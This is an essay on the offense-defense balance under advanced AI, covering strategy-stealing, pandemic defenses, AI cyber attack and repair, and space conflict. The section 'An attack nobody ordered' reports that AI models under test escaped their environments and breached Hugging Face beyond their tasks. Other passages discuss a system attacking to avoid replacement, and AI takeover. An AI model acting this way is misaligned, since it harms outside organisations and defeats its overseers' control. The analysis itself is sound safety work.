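Many people hope that, if powerful AI is widely available, systems that serve their owners will hold off hostile ones. Christiano gave this hope a precise form in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The assumption is that, for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources have an equally effective one.

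Suppose hostile systems hold 1 percent of the world's resources, and people hold the other 99 percent and have AI they can trust. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the hostile systems, and each group could copy the hostile systems' best strategy. By symmetry, every group should expect the same share of influence as the hostile systems, so people should expect to keep about 99 percent of it.

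The reasoning works for competition over wealth or territory, but it may fail when one side can destroy the other. People can keep up with a rival by copying its investments, but they can't protect themselves from a pathogen by releasing another. The pathogen might kill people and leave hostile AI systems unharmed, so those systems could start with 1 percent of the resources and end with all of them. Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. The assumption also requires trustworthy AI to be about as capable as hostile AI.

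In *What Does It Take to Defend the World against Out-of-Control AGIs?* (2022), the researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that helpful AI systems would be enough to protect the world from out-of-control ones. He argued that destruction is often easier than protection, and that careful owners would keep their systems within laws and social norms that an out-of-control system could ignore. Even if most developers were careful, the world would still have to survive the mistakes of a careless few.

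Buterin is also skeptical of a balance among many AI systems. Ethereum's developers try to stop any single program from running most of their network, and it took deliberate, coordinated effort to reduce the leading program's share from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. An AI system that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for such an effort, and Buterin doubts that humans could restore the balance once AI systems were more powerful than them. In terms of Hirshleifer's model, a small lead would grow until one rival held nearly everything. Buterin therefore prefers tools that extend human abilities, and eventually a close merger of people and machines. Nielsen objects that enhancing humans could speed up the same race to develop dangerous technology.

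In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) compare offense and defense domain by domain. They rate biology as strongly offense-dominant today and software as moderately so. They think the balance in physical defense depends on the situation, and they are uncertain about persuasion and economic competition. They call these ratings speculative, and AI tools helped with about half of the post, so the ratings are best treated as open questions.

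Their more useful contribution is what they call the "single domain theorem", which holds that attackers need to win in only one domain if that is enough to take over. This affects how to count defenses. Suppose each defense independently stops 90 percent of attacks. An attack that must get past four of them succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can try five domains, each with only one such defense, has about a 41 percent chance of getting through.

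Some domains may never become secure. The essay *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* expects AI to make hacking prohibitively hard, but notes that walls are made of ordinary matter, which even a fairly weak laser can cut. If software became secure, the main weakness would then be the physical computers.

The law also limits defensive systems, while a hostile system could steal money, break into computers and hire people under false names. A security company's AI could protect its clients' machines but might have no right to enter anyone else's. A police AI could act only after someone broke the law, and only within its own territory. An army's AI could operate abroad, but the target country might treat this as an act of war. otto.barten and Martin add that some owners may want their AI to take over, so the danger would remain even if AIs reliably obeyed their owners. Defenders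 also have advantages, including legal access to money and the cooperation of governments.

How well these defenses work depends largely on how capable the first hostile systems are. Toby Ord suggests that a system that expects its developers to replace it within months might attack as soon as it has any chance of winning. Early attacks would then be weak, and defenders could learn from them. In a comment on the post, Seth Herd argues that defenses of this kind may work against AI at about the human level, but not against systems that can invent and plan far better than people. He thinks the defenses would improve safety for months or years, which might still be long enough to matter.

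## Protection against engineered pandemics since 2020

Among the domains they compared, otto.barten and Martin rated biology the most favorable to attackers. The usual reason, which Dario Amodei gives in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is that a pathogen spreads faster than people can organize a response. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries more about biology than about any other way individuals and small groups could misuse AI. He thinks new technology could eventually shift this balance toward defense, but he expects protection to depend mostly on prevention until then.

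A vaccine may arrive too late to prevent widespread infection. Kevin Esvelt notes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus's genome, but that testing, manufacturing and distributing it take far longer. American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days. In the 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the Covid virus, it infected about a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. A virus released in several places at once would spread even faster.

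If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would lead to about ten billion in 100 days, which is more than the world's population. If they doubled every week, one case would lead to only about 20,000 in the same time. A vaccine that is much too late for the faster outbreak could therefore be in time for the slower one.

Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks countries could make themselves almost immune to attacks with engineered pathogens by stopping the pathogens before they reach people's bodies. Filters, respirators and germ-killing lamps can do this even if nobody has identified the pathogen yet. He proposes delaying attackers' access to dangerous pathogens while countries build systems to detect outbreaks and block transmission.

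### How far transmission has to fall

R is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak shrinks if R is below 1, so defenders have to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R. That is 67 percent if R is 3, roughly the value for the first Covid strain, and 90 percent if R is 10. Measles has an R above 10 in a population without immunity.

No single measure has to achieve the whole reduction, because the effects of independent measures multiply. The table starts with 100 cases of a disease with an R of 10:

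| Measures that each halve transmission | R | New cases in the fifth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 | 5 | About 310,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | About 9,800 |
| 3 | 1.25 | About 300 |
| 4 | About 0.6 | About 10 |

With three measures, the outbreak still grows, though slowly. Adding a fourth that is no more effective than the others brings R below 1, and the outbreak dies out.

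Multiplying the effects of several measures works only if the measures cover the same contacts. If half of all transmission happens at home, even perfect protection everywhere else would lower R only from 10 to 5. Two measures can also fail together, as when the same people refuse both respirators and tests.

### Finding an outbreak early

Ordinary tests detect particular diseases, so they can miss a new one. Esvelt proposes daily untargeted sequencing of wastewater from the world's busiest airports and the flights arriving there. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. A sequence that becomes more common week after week is a sign that something is spreading, even if no one has seen it before. Once scientists know the sequence, they can use cheaper and more sensitive tests to map how far it has spread.

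In 2022 Esvelt estimated that monitoring air travelers would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that a system that also covered the environment would cost a couple of billion. SecureBio, a nonprofit he co-founded, has since published studies of wastewater sequencing and indoor air sampling.

Better detection gains the most time against diseases that spread slowly. A system that detects a disease when one traveler in 1,000 has it, instead of one in 100, gives warning about 3.3 doublings earlier. That is ten days if cases double every three days, but about 20 months if they double every six months. Ten days would be enough to hand out stored equipment, but not to manufacture more.

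### Keeping essential services running

In a very deadly pandemic, the collapse of food, water and power supplies could kill people who never caught the disease. Esvelt would therefore give the best respirators to the workers who provide them. In the United States, people who supply food, water and energy or maintain order make up 4.6 percent of the population. Adding health care and critical manufacturing workers raises the share to just over 10 percent, and adding everyone else officials define as essential raises it to 16.5 percent. The last figure includes many people who can work from home, such as those in financial services.

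If R were 10 and respirators worked perfectly for the wearer, stopping the epidemic with respirators alone would require more than 90 percent of people to wear them wherever they might catch the disease. A stockpile for a tenth of the population could keep society functioning, but other measures would have to bring R below 1.

Esvelt's proposed respirator uses a battery-powered pump to supply filtered air. He calculates that someone who shared a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a good filter would reduce this to between one and six. Even those few might be enough to infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germ-killing lights. Wearers could also infect themselves by touching the outside of the respirator as they took it off. In 2022 nobody had developed an affordable model that would reliably protect an untrained person and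 stay comfortable for a whole working day. Comfort matters because a respirator protects people only while they wear it. Workers must also trust it enough to come to work.

The protection also has to last until vaccines or other measures end the danger. If each worker had a 0.1 percent chance of infection per day, about 18 percent would catch the disease in 200 days. At 0.01 percent per day, only 2 percent would. Many filters gradually lose the electrical charge that helps them trap particles, and eventually clog, according to *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. Researchers are developing a washable material that light can recharge. Countries would also need spare parts for power stations and waterworks, because foreign factories might have closed.

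Esvelt estimates that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost under $300 per person. For the United States, that is about $15 billion if the figure is per protected worker, or about $100 billion if it is per resident.

### Cleaning indoor air

Air cleaning protects people without requiring them to do anything, so it is useful before anyone notices an outbreak. It could also reduce everyday illness. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker.

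The most promising method is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nanometers. It damages microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of human skin and eyes, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which far-UVC removed airborne bacteria as effectively as replacing a room's air 35 to 184 times an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five air changes an hour.

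How much far-UVC can achieve depends on how much of it people can safely receive. Esvelt estimates the share of pathogens it would eliminate at three levels of exposure:

| Exposure | Fine airborne particles, in 5 minutes | Droplets, in 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| International limit (23 mJ/cm² a day) | About 80% | Almost none |
| American limit for skin (478 mJ/cm² a day) | Over 99% | About 5% |
| Extra light while people speak (1 mJ/cm² a second) | Over 99% | About 90% |

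The last column matters for very contagious diseases, which can spread during a conversation before weaker light has time to work. Eight hours of the extra light would be about 60 times the American limit. Esvelt thinks research might show that dose to be safe, and sensors could switch on the light only when someone talks or coughs. But the Danish lamps that Kristensen and colleagues tested in 2024 and 2025 stayed within the international limit of 23 millijoules per square centimeter.

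Results from buildings in normal use are much weaker than those from laboratories. Kristensen and colleagues put far-UVC lamps in two Danish nursing homes and compared them with ten others for six months. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections. The home with lamps in the bedrooms as well had 31 percent fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The smaller reduction in the home with more lamps suggests that something else differed between the homes. For example, staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the first home and weekly in the second. The researchers call the result preliminary. They didn't assign homes to groups at random, and their affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer.

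*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of older ultraviolet technology, which cleans air as it passes through or near a device. The researchers switched devices on and off in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. The rate of respiratory infection was 9 percent lower with the devices on, but the result was also compatible with no effect. A later analysis of the trend over the whole trial found a statistically significant 12 percent reduction in weekly infections. Cutting transmission by about 10 percent would lower an R of 3 to 2.7.

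A British trial of portable air filters compared 48 nursing homes that received them with 47 that didn't, and found no benefit. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, critics calculated that the filters cleaned the air only once or twice an hour. Homes counted as compliant if they ran the filters at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly chose the lowest setting because of the noise. One resident was switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what powerful, constantly running filters could do, but good evidence that people may not use the equipment as intended.

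Better trials are under way or awaiting analysis. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some contain hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents know which ones are filtered. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. Nix and colleagues designed a randomized trial of far-UVC itself to compare respiratory infections in long-term care over three years.

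Evidence is lacking partly because of money. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* points out that a company that paid for a large trial would also help its competitors, who could use the result to sell similar lamps. The same problem leaves other protective technology underfunded. Installation is also expensive. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) mentions preliminary analyses that suggest far-UVC could be highly cost-effective, but lists the initial investment as an obstacle. In 2022, lamps for 100 square meters cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people worked in that space, illness would cost about $20,000 a year, so the most expensive lamps would break even only if they prevented all of it. Light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but Esvelt estimated that their efficiency would first have to improve at least fiftyfold.

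### Vaccines and DNA screening

Esvelt recommends building factories around the world that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and preparing trials in advance so that they can begin among the contacts of the first patients. But he objects to relying on vaccines. More than two-thirds of the money requested for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan was for biomedicine, and after decades of research there is still no vaccine against HIV.

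The "delay" part of Esvelt's plan is meant to keep attackers from obtaining a pathogen at all. He estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people had the training to assemble a virus from published information, but he knew of no credible example of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He wants governments to stop funding searches for such viruses and to agree on a treaty against the experiments that would identify them. Researchers would lose some warning of natural pandemics, but Esvelt expects the searches to cause far more deaths than they prevent, because most animal viruses never spread to people.

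Companies that make DNA to order can also screen customers and orders. Esvelt thinks secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access to dangerous DNA by more than a factor of 100. By the many-attackers calculation, expected attacks would fall by the same factor if the people screening stopped were as likely to attack as those it missed. Screening is far from universal. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026 he noted that the United States had no federal screening requirement.

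Biology might remain offense-dominant by the cost ratio even if the whole plan worked, since protection would cost billions of dollars and an attack might cost far less. But the same respirators and lamps would work against many kinds of attack and against natural diseases. Governments can afford to spend much more than a small group of attackers, so they could keep people safe despite an unfavorable ratio.

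Protection could also make some attacks more attractive. Esvelt considers pandemic weapons almost useless to powerful states because those states can't control where the disease spreads. But a state that protected only its own population would have less reason to fear its own weapon. The blog The Course Correct gives the example of border walls. Sharing protective equipment and designs widely would reduce this danger, because potential victims would have them too.

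### Pathogens that get around the barriers

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt discusses "wildfire" pandemics, which spread fast and visibly, and "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people before anyone notices. Stockpiled respirators don't help against a disease nobody knows about. Sequencing could reveal it, and air cleaning could slow it if it spread through the air. Barriers such as air cleaning don't need to target a particular pathogen, but they do need to block the way it spreads. Cleaner air would not have stopped HIV, which had killed about 36 million people by 2022, because it spreads mainly through sex and blood.

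Pathogens that survive outside the body are harder to eliminate. Milner, Memic and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces*, found that two to four hours of far-UVC reduced contamination in nursing-home rooms while the residents were out. That might control a disease that spreads through door handles and bed rails, but far-UVC can't treat all of a country's soil and water. If people keep catching a disease from the environment, it doesn't die out even when R is below 1. With an R of 0.6, each infection from the environment leads to about 2.5 cases, including the first, and the total number of cases stays proportional to the number of such infections.

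Mirror bacteria would be the extreme case. Most molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize or digest such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment. An accompanying report concluded that someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. Amodei describes a worst case in which they destroy all life on Earth, though he says it is very uncertain whether anyone could make them and what they would do.

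Respirators and filters could still protect people indoors, since they stop particles whatever their chemistry. But crops grow outdoors, and feeding one person takes thousands of square feet of land, so protecting the food supply would mean enclosing far more space than a country's homes and offices. Prevention is therefore much more promising. The scientists proposed that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and researchers met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks and possible limits. Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with most dangerous technology, because nobody has built a mirror organism and chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without one.

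### AI help for inexperienced attackers

Amodei argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon seldom want to, because they usually have long training, stable careers and much to lose. He fears that AI could give that skill to people who have only the motive. He takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for months of work or prefer other kinds of violence, but he considers this weak protection because a single exception could kill millions.

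The best public test of AI assistance in a real laboratory gave mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to work without instruction on five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The AI companies' classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off.

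Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, and they got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the AI models often made mistakes when participants had to choose the right DNA and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

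The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial was too small to settle the question. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Amodei reported that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas. A doubling on a typical task would fall within the trial's range and a tripling would not, although the two sets of measurements may cover different work.

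Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. AI models have improved considerably since the trial ended in August 2025, and people are getting better at using them. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Screening DNA orders could therefore still stop someone who had learned everything they needed from an AI model.

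## Software attack and defense in 2025 and 2026

The balance between offense and defense is much easier to study in software than in biology, where nobody can release a real pathogen to test the defenses. Researchers can build a network of computers, let an AI model attack it a dozen times and rebuild it afterwards, and real attacks provide more evidence every week. The balance is also probably changing fastest in software, because AI models that write code well can also find flaws in it.

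### Why defenders might win in the end

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of offensive-then-defensive scaling, defenders win in the end because a fixed program has a limited number of flaws. A program's owner can also search for flaws before releasing it, usually with help from the people who wrote it.

Cryptography favors the defender even more strongly. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys and adds almost no work for the owner. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Attackers therefore look for mistakes in how people use cryptography. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in October that eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had generated eight secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out, including one that was just the number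 4.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program's code meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out whole classes of flaw, such as those that let a program write to memory it shouldn't touch. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the computer). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, while the proof has about 200,000 and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. A modern browser has tens of millions of lines, so proving all of it the same way would take far too much labor. AI could reduce that labor, and its mistakes would do little harm because a small program can check every step of a proof.

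A proof that software is correct is only as reliable as its specification and assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

### Why one flaw can be enough

An attacker may need only one flaw that the owner missed, and new code keeps adding flaws. AI may increase their number. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Veracode that about 44 percent of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk.

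Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage servers, for more than two months before a fix was available. Other systems never get fixes. In November 2026, the manufacturer SonicWall urged customers to replace an old generation of its firewalls immediately. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years.

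### How fast attack has improved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the same tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could do at this success rate was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

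These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure its limit.

AISI also lets models attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network had planted weaknesses and nobody defending it.

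In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the level below, "High", to include models that give meaningful help with complex intrusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra did this to a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI was judging its own product, but AISI's next test supported the rating.

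AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That figure excludes the cost of developing the model, which an attacker who obtains a finished model doesn't have to pay.

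The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders responded, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

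Real attackers also use AI. Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released software patch into a working attack with no human involved. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These reports show that AI-assisted attacks happen, but not how many would have succeeded without AI.

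### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models gained access to the internet and entered other organizations' systems, which was not part of their assigned tasks. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

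Hugging Face's defenders caught and contained the intrusion before they knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So a prepared organization can limit the damage even when it fails to keep an advanced model out.

OpenAI later recreated some of the conditions in a simulation. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, a more capable model, never did. So a more capable model is not always more likely to attack on its own initiative, though Astra could do more damage if someone used it for an attack.

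### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated defense in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help, including flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for real ones. Each task cost about $150 on average. The competition showed that one system can both find and repair flaws cheaply, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

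In April 2026, Anthropic began a larger effort by giving its Mythos Preview model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft before any public release (Anthropic, 2026). By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

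Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

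By November the gap between findings and repairs had widened. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and only 217 repairs, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

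These figures probably understate what the effort has achieved. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own code. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger. Anthropic claims its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but that figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many flaws they repaired. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders cannot check such claims while Anthropic withholds the details. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

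Flaws seem to get fixed fastest when the organization that finds them also owns the code. Companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own programs patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to persuade an outside maintainer to accept a report. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or roughly 490 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before. It attributes the volume to AI.

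New evidence also suggests that separate searchers find the same flaws, which Rescorla doubted. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. The November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher then discovered it independently. Such overlap means that defenders' repairs take flaws away from attackers, and that leaving a known flaw unrepaired is more dangerous.

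Overlap can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one searcher finds 100 flaws in a program, and another, working independently, finds 50, including five that the first also found. The first searcher found a tenth of the second's flaws, and so apparently about a tenth of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 1,000. The true number is probably higher, since both searchers will tend to find the easiest flaws. As defenders run out of flaws to discover, nearly every one they find should be a duplicate. Duplicates make up only about 4 percent of Anthropic's ledger, which suggests that defenders are still far from finding all the flaws in most of this software, although the ledger doesn't record every overlap.

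Attackers are known to have used only a tiny fraction of the flaws that researchers have published. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws published in 2026, about 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. So far, the sharp increase in discoveries has not led to a similar increase in attacks, though these counts miss attacks that nobody has noticed.

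### The patching gap

A patch protects only the systems whose owners install it. Releasing one can help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

Suppose, as an illustration, that owners patch half the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

0.5<sup>*t*/30</sup>

If attackers have a working exploit (a way to use the flaw) on day 15, 71 percent of systems are still exposed. If AI helps them produce it on day 1, 98 percent are. The table adds two faster rates of patching, and counts how long the average system stays exposed once the exploit exists:

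| Time to patch half the remaining systems | Exposed if the exploit appears on day 15 | Exposed if it appears on day 1 | Average exposure, exploit on day 15 | Average exposure, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71% | 98% | 31 days | 42 days |
| 10 days | 35% | 93% | 5 days | 13 days |
| 2 days | 0.6% | 71% | Under 1 hour | 2 days |

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also deploy the repairs faster. When the exploit appears on day 1, owners have to patch 15 times as fast to bring the share of systems exposed back to 71 percent. But faster patching also shortens the time that the remaining systems stay exposed. Even with the earlier exploit, patching half of the unpatched systems every ten days leaves the average system exposed for less than half as long as in the original example.

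The calculation assumes that every owner eventually installs the patch. If 5 percent never do, their systems stay exposed however quickly everyone else acts. Haigh advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours and to take offline any systems they cannot patch or monitor.

A rushed patch can break a system or add a new flaw. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of a faulty patch. Measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as removing unnecessary internet connections and watching for intruders, can protect a system in the meantime.

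### How long the defenders' head start lasts

AI companies are trying to give defenders time by letting them use the strongest models first. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations, many of them suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic hopes this work will lead to a permanent advantage for defenders (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced security skills, then admit more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

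Defenders need some of the same abilities as attackers, so these companies have to decide how much to allow. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted organizations. In a test of 50 difficult security tasks, the safeguards at the basic defensive level blocked 46. At the next level, for people with permission to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. Strict safeguards limit the dangerous help available to attackers who get through the vetting, but they limit honest defenders too. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need the best tools, but the two rounds of its program reached about 200 organizations.

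One way to estimate the head start is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a February model on individual tasks and a November 2025 model on cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a later estimate from the research organization Epoch AI, which also falls within the 4-to-7-month range.

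By this measure, open-weight models should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that the past lag may not apply to such a large jump. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at the hardest attack tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare for the most advanced attacks than for ordinary ones.

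Defenders may also have no head start, because some attackers don't need an open-weight model. A government could develop its own model or steal one. Criminals can try to trick a closed model into helping them. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, which leaves about one in 12 for other safeguards to catch. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so defenders had no head start against it.

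Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper when they catch up with closed models. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker could make many more attempts for the same money. Defenders, including small organizations that no company had admitted to its program, could also search their own code more cheaply.

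A head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before it ends. In the patching example, seven months is enough to protect 99 percent of systems only if the repair exists at the start. After nearly seven months of Anthropic's program, its ledger listed repairs for less than 1 percent of the flaws the program had found in open-source software.

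## War between stars and galaxies

Distance protects a target in space in two ways. Whatever the attacker sends takes time to arrive, and the attacker's information about the target is out of date. Both delays are tiny for satellites around the Earth and last millions of years between galaxies, so the balance between attack and defense in space depends heavily on scale.

Anders Sandberg made this argument in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. A missile would take months to reach Mars, and its targets could move away in the meantime. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast. Sandberg thought distance might protect neighboring stars at first, but less so once people learned to travel between them. A war across a whole galaxy would again be very slow. He expected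 the universe as a whole to be peaceful, because its most distant regions are moving apart too fast to exchange signals. He called the question very unclear, since the answer depends partly on physics.

### Earth orbit

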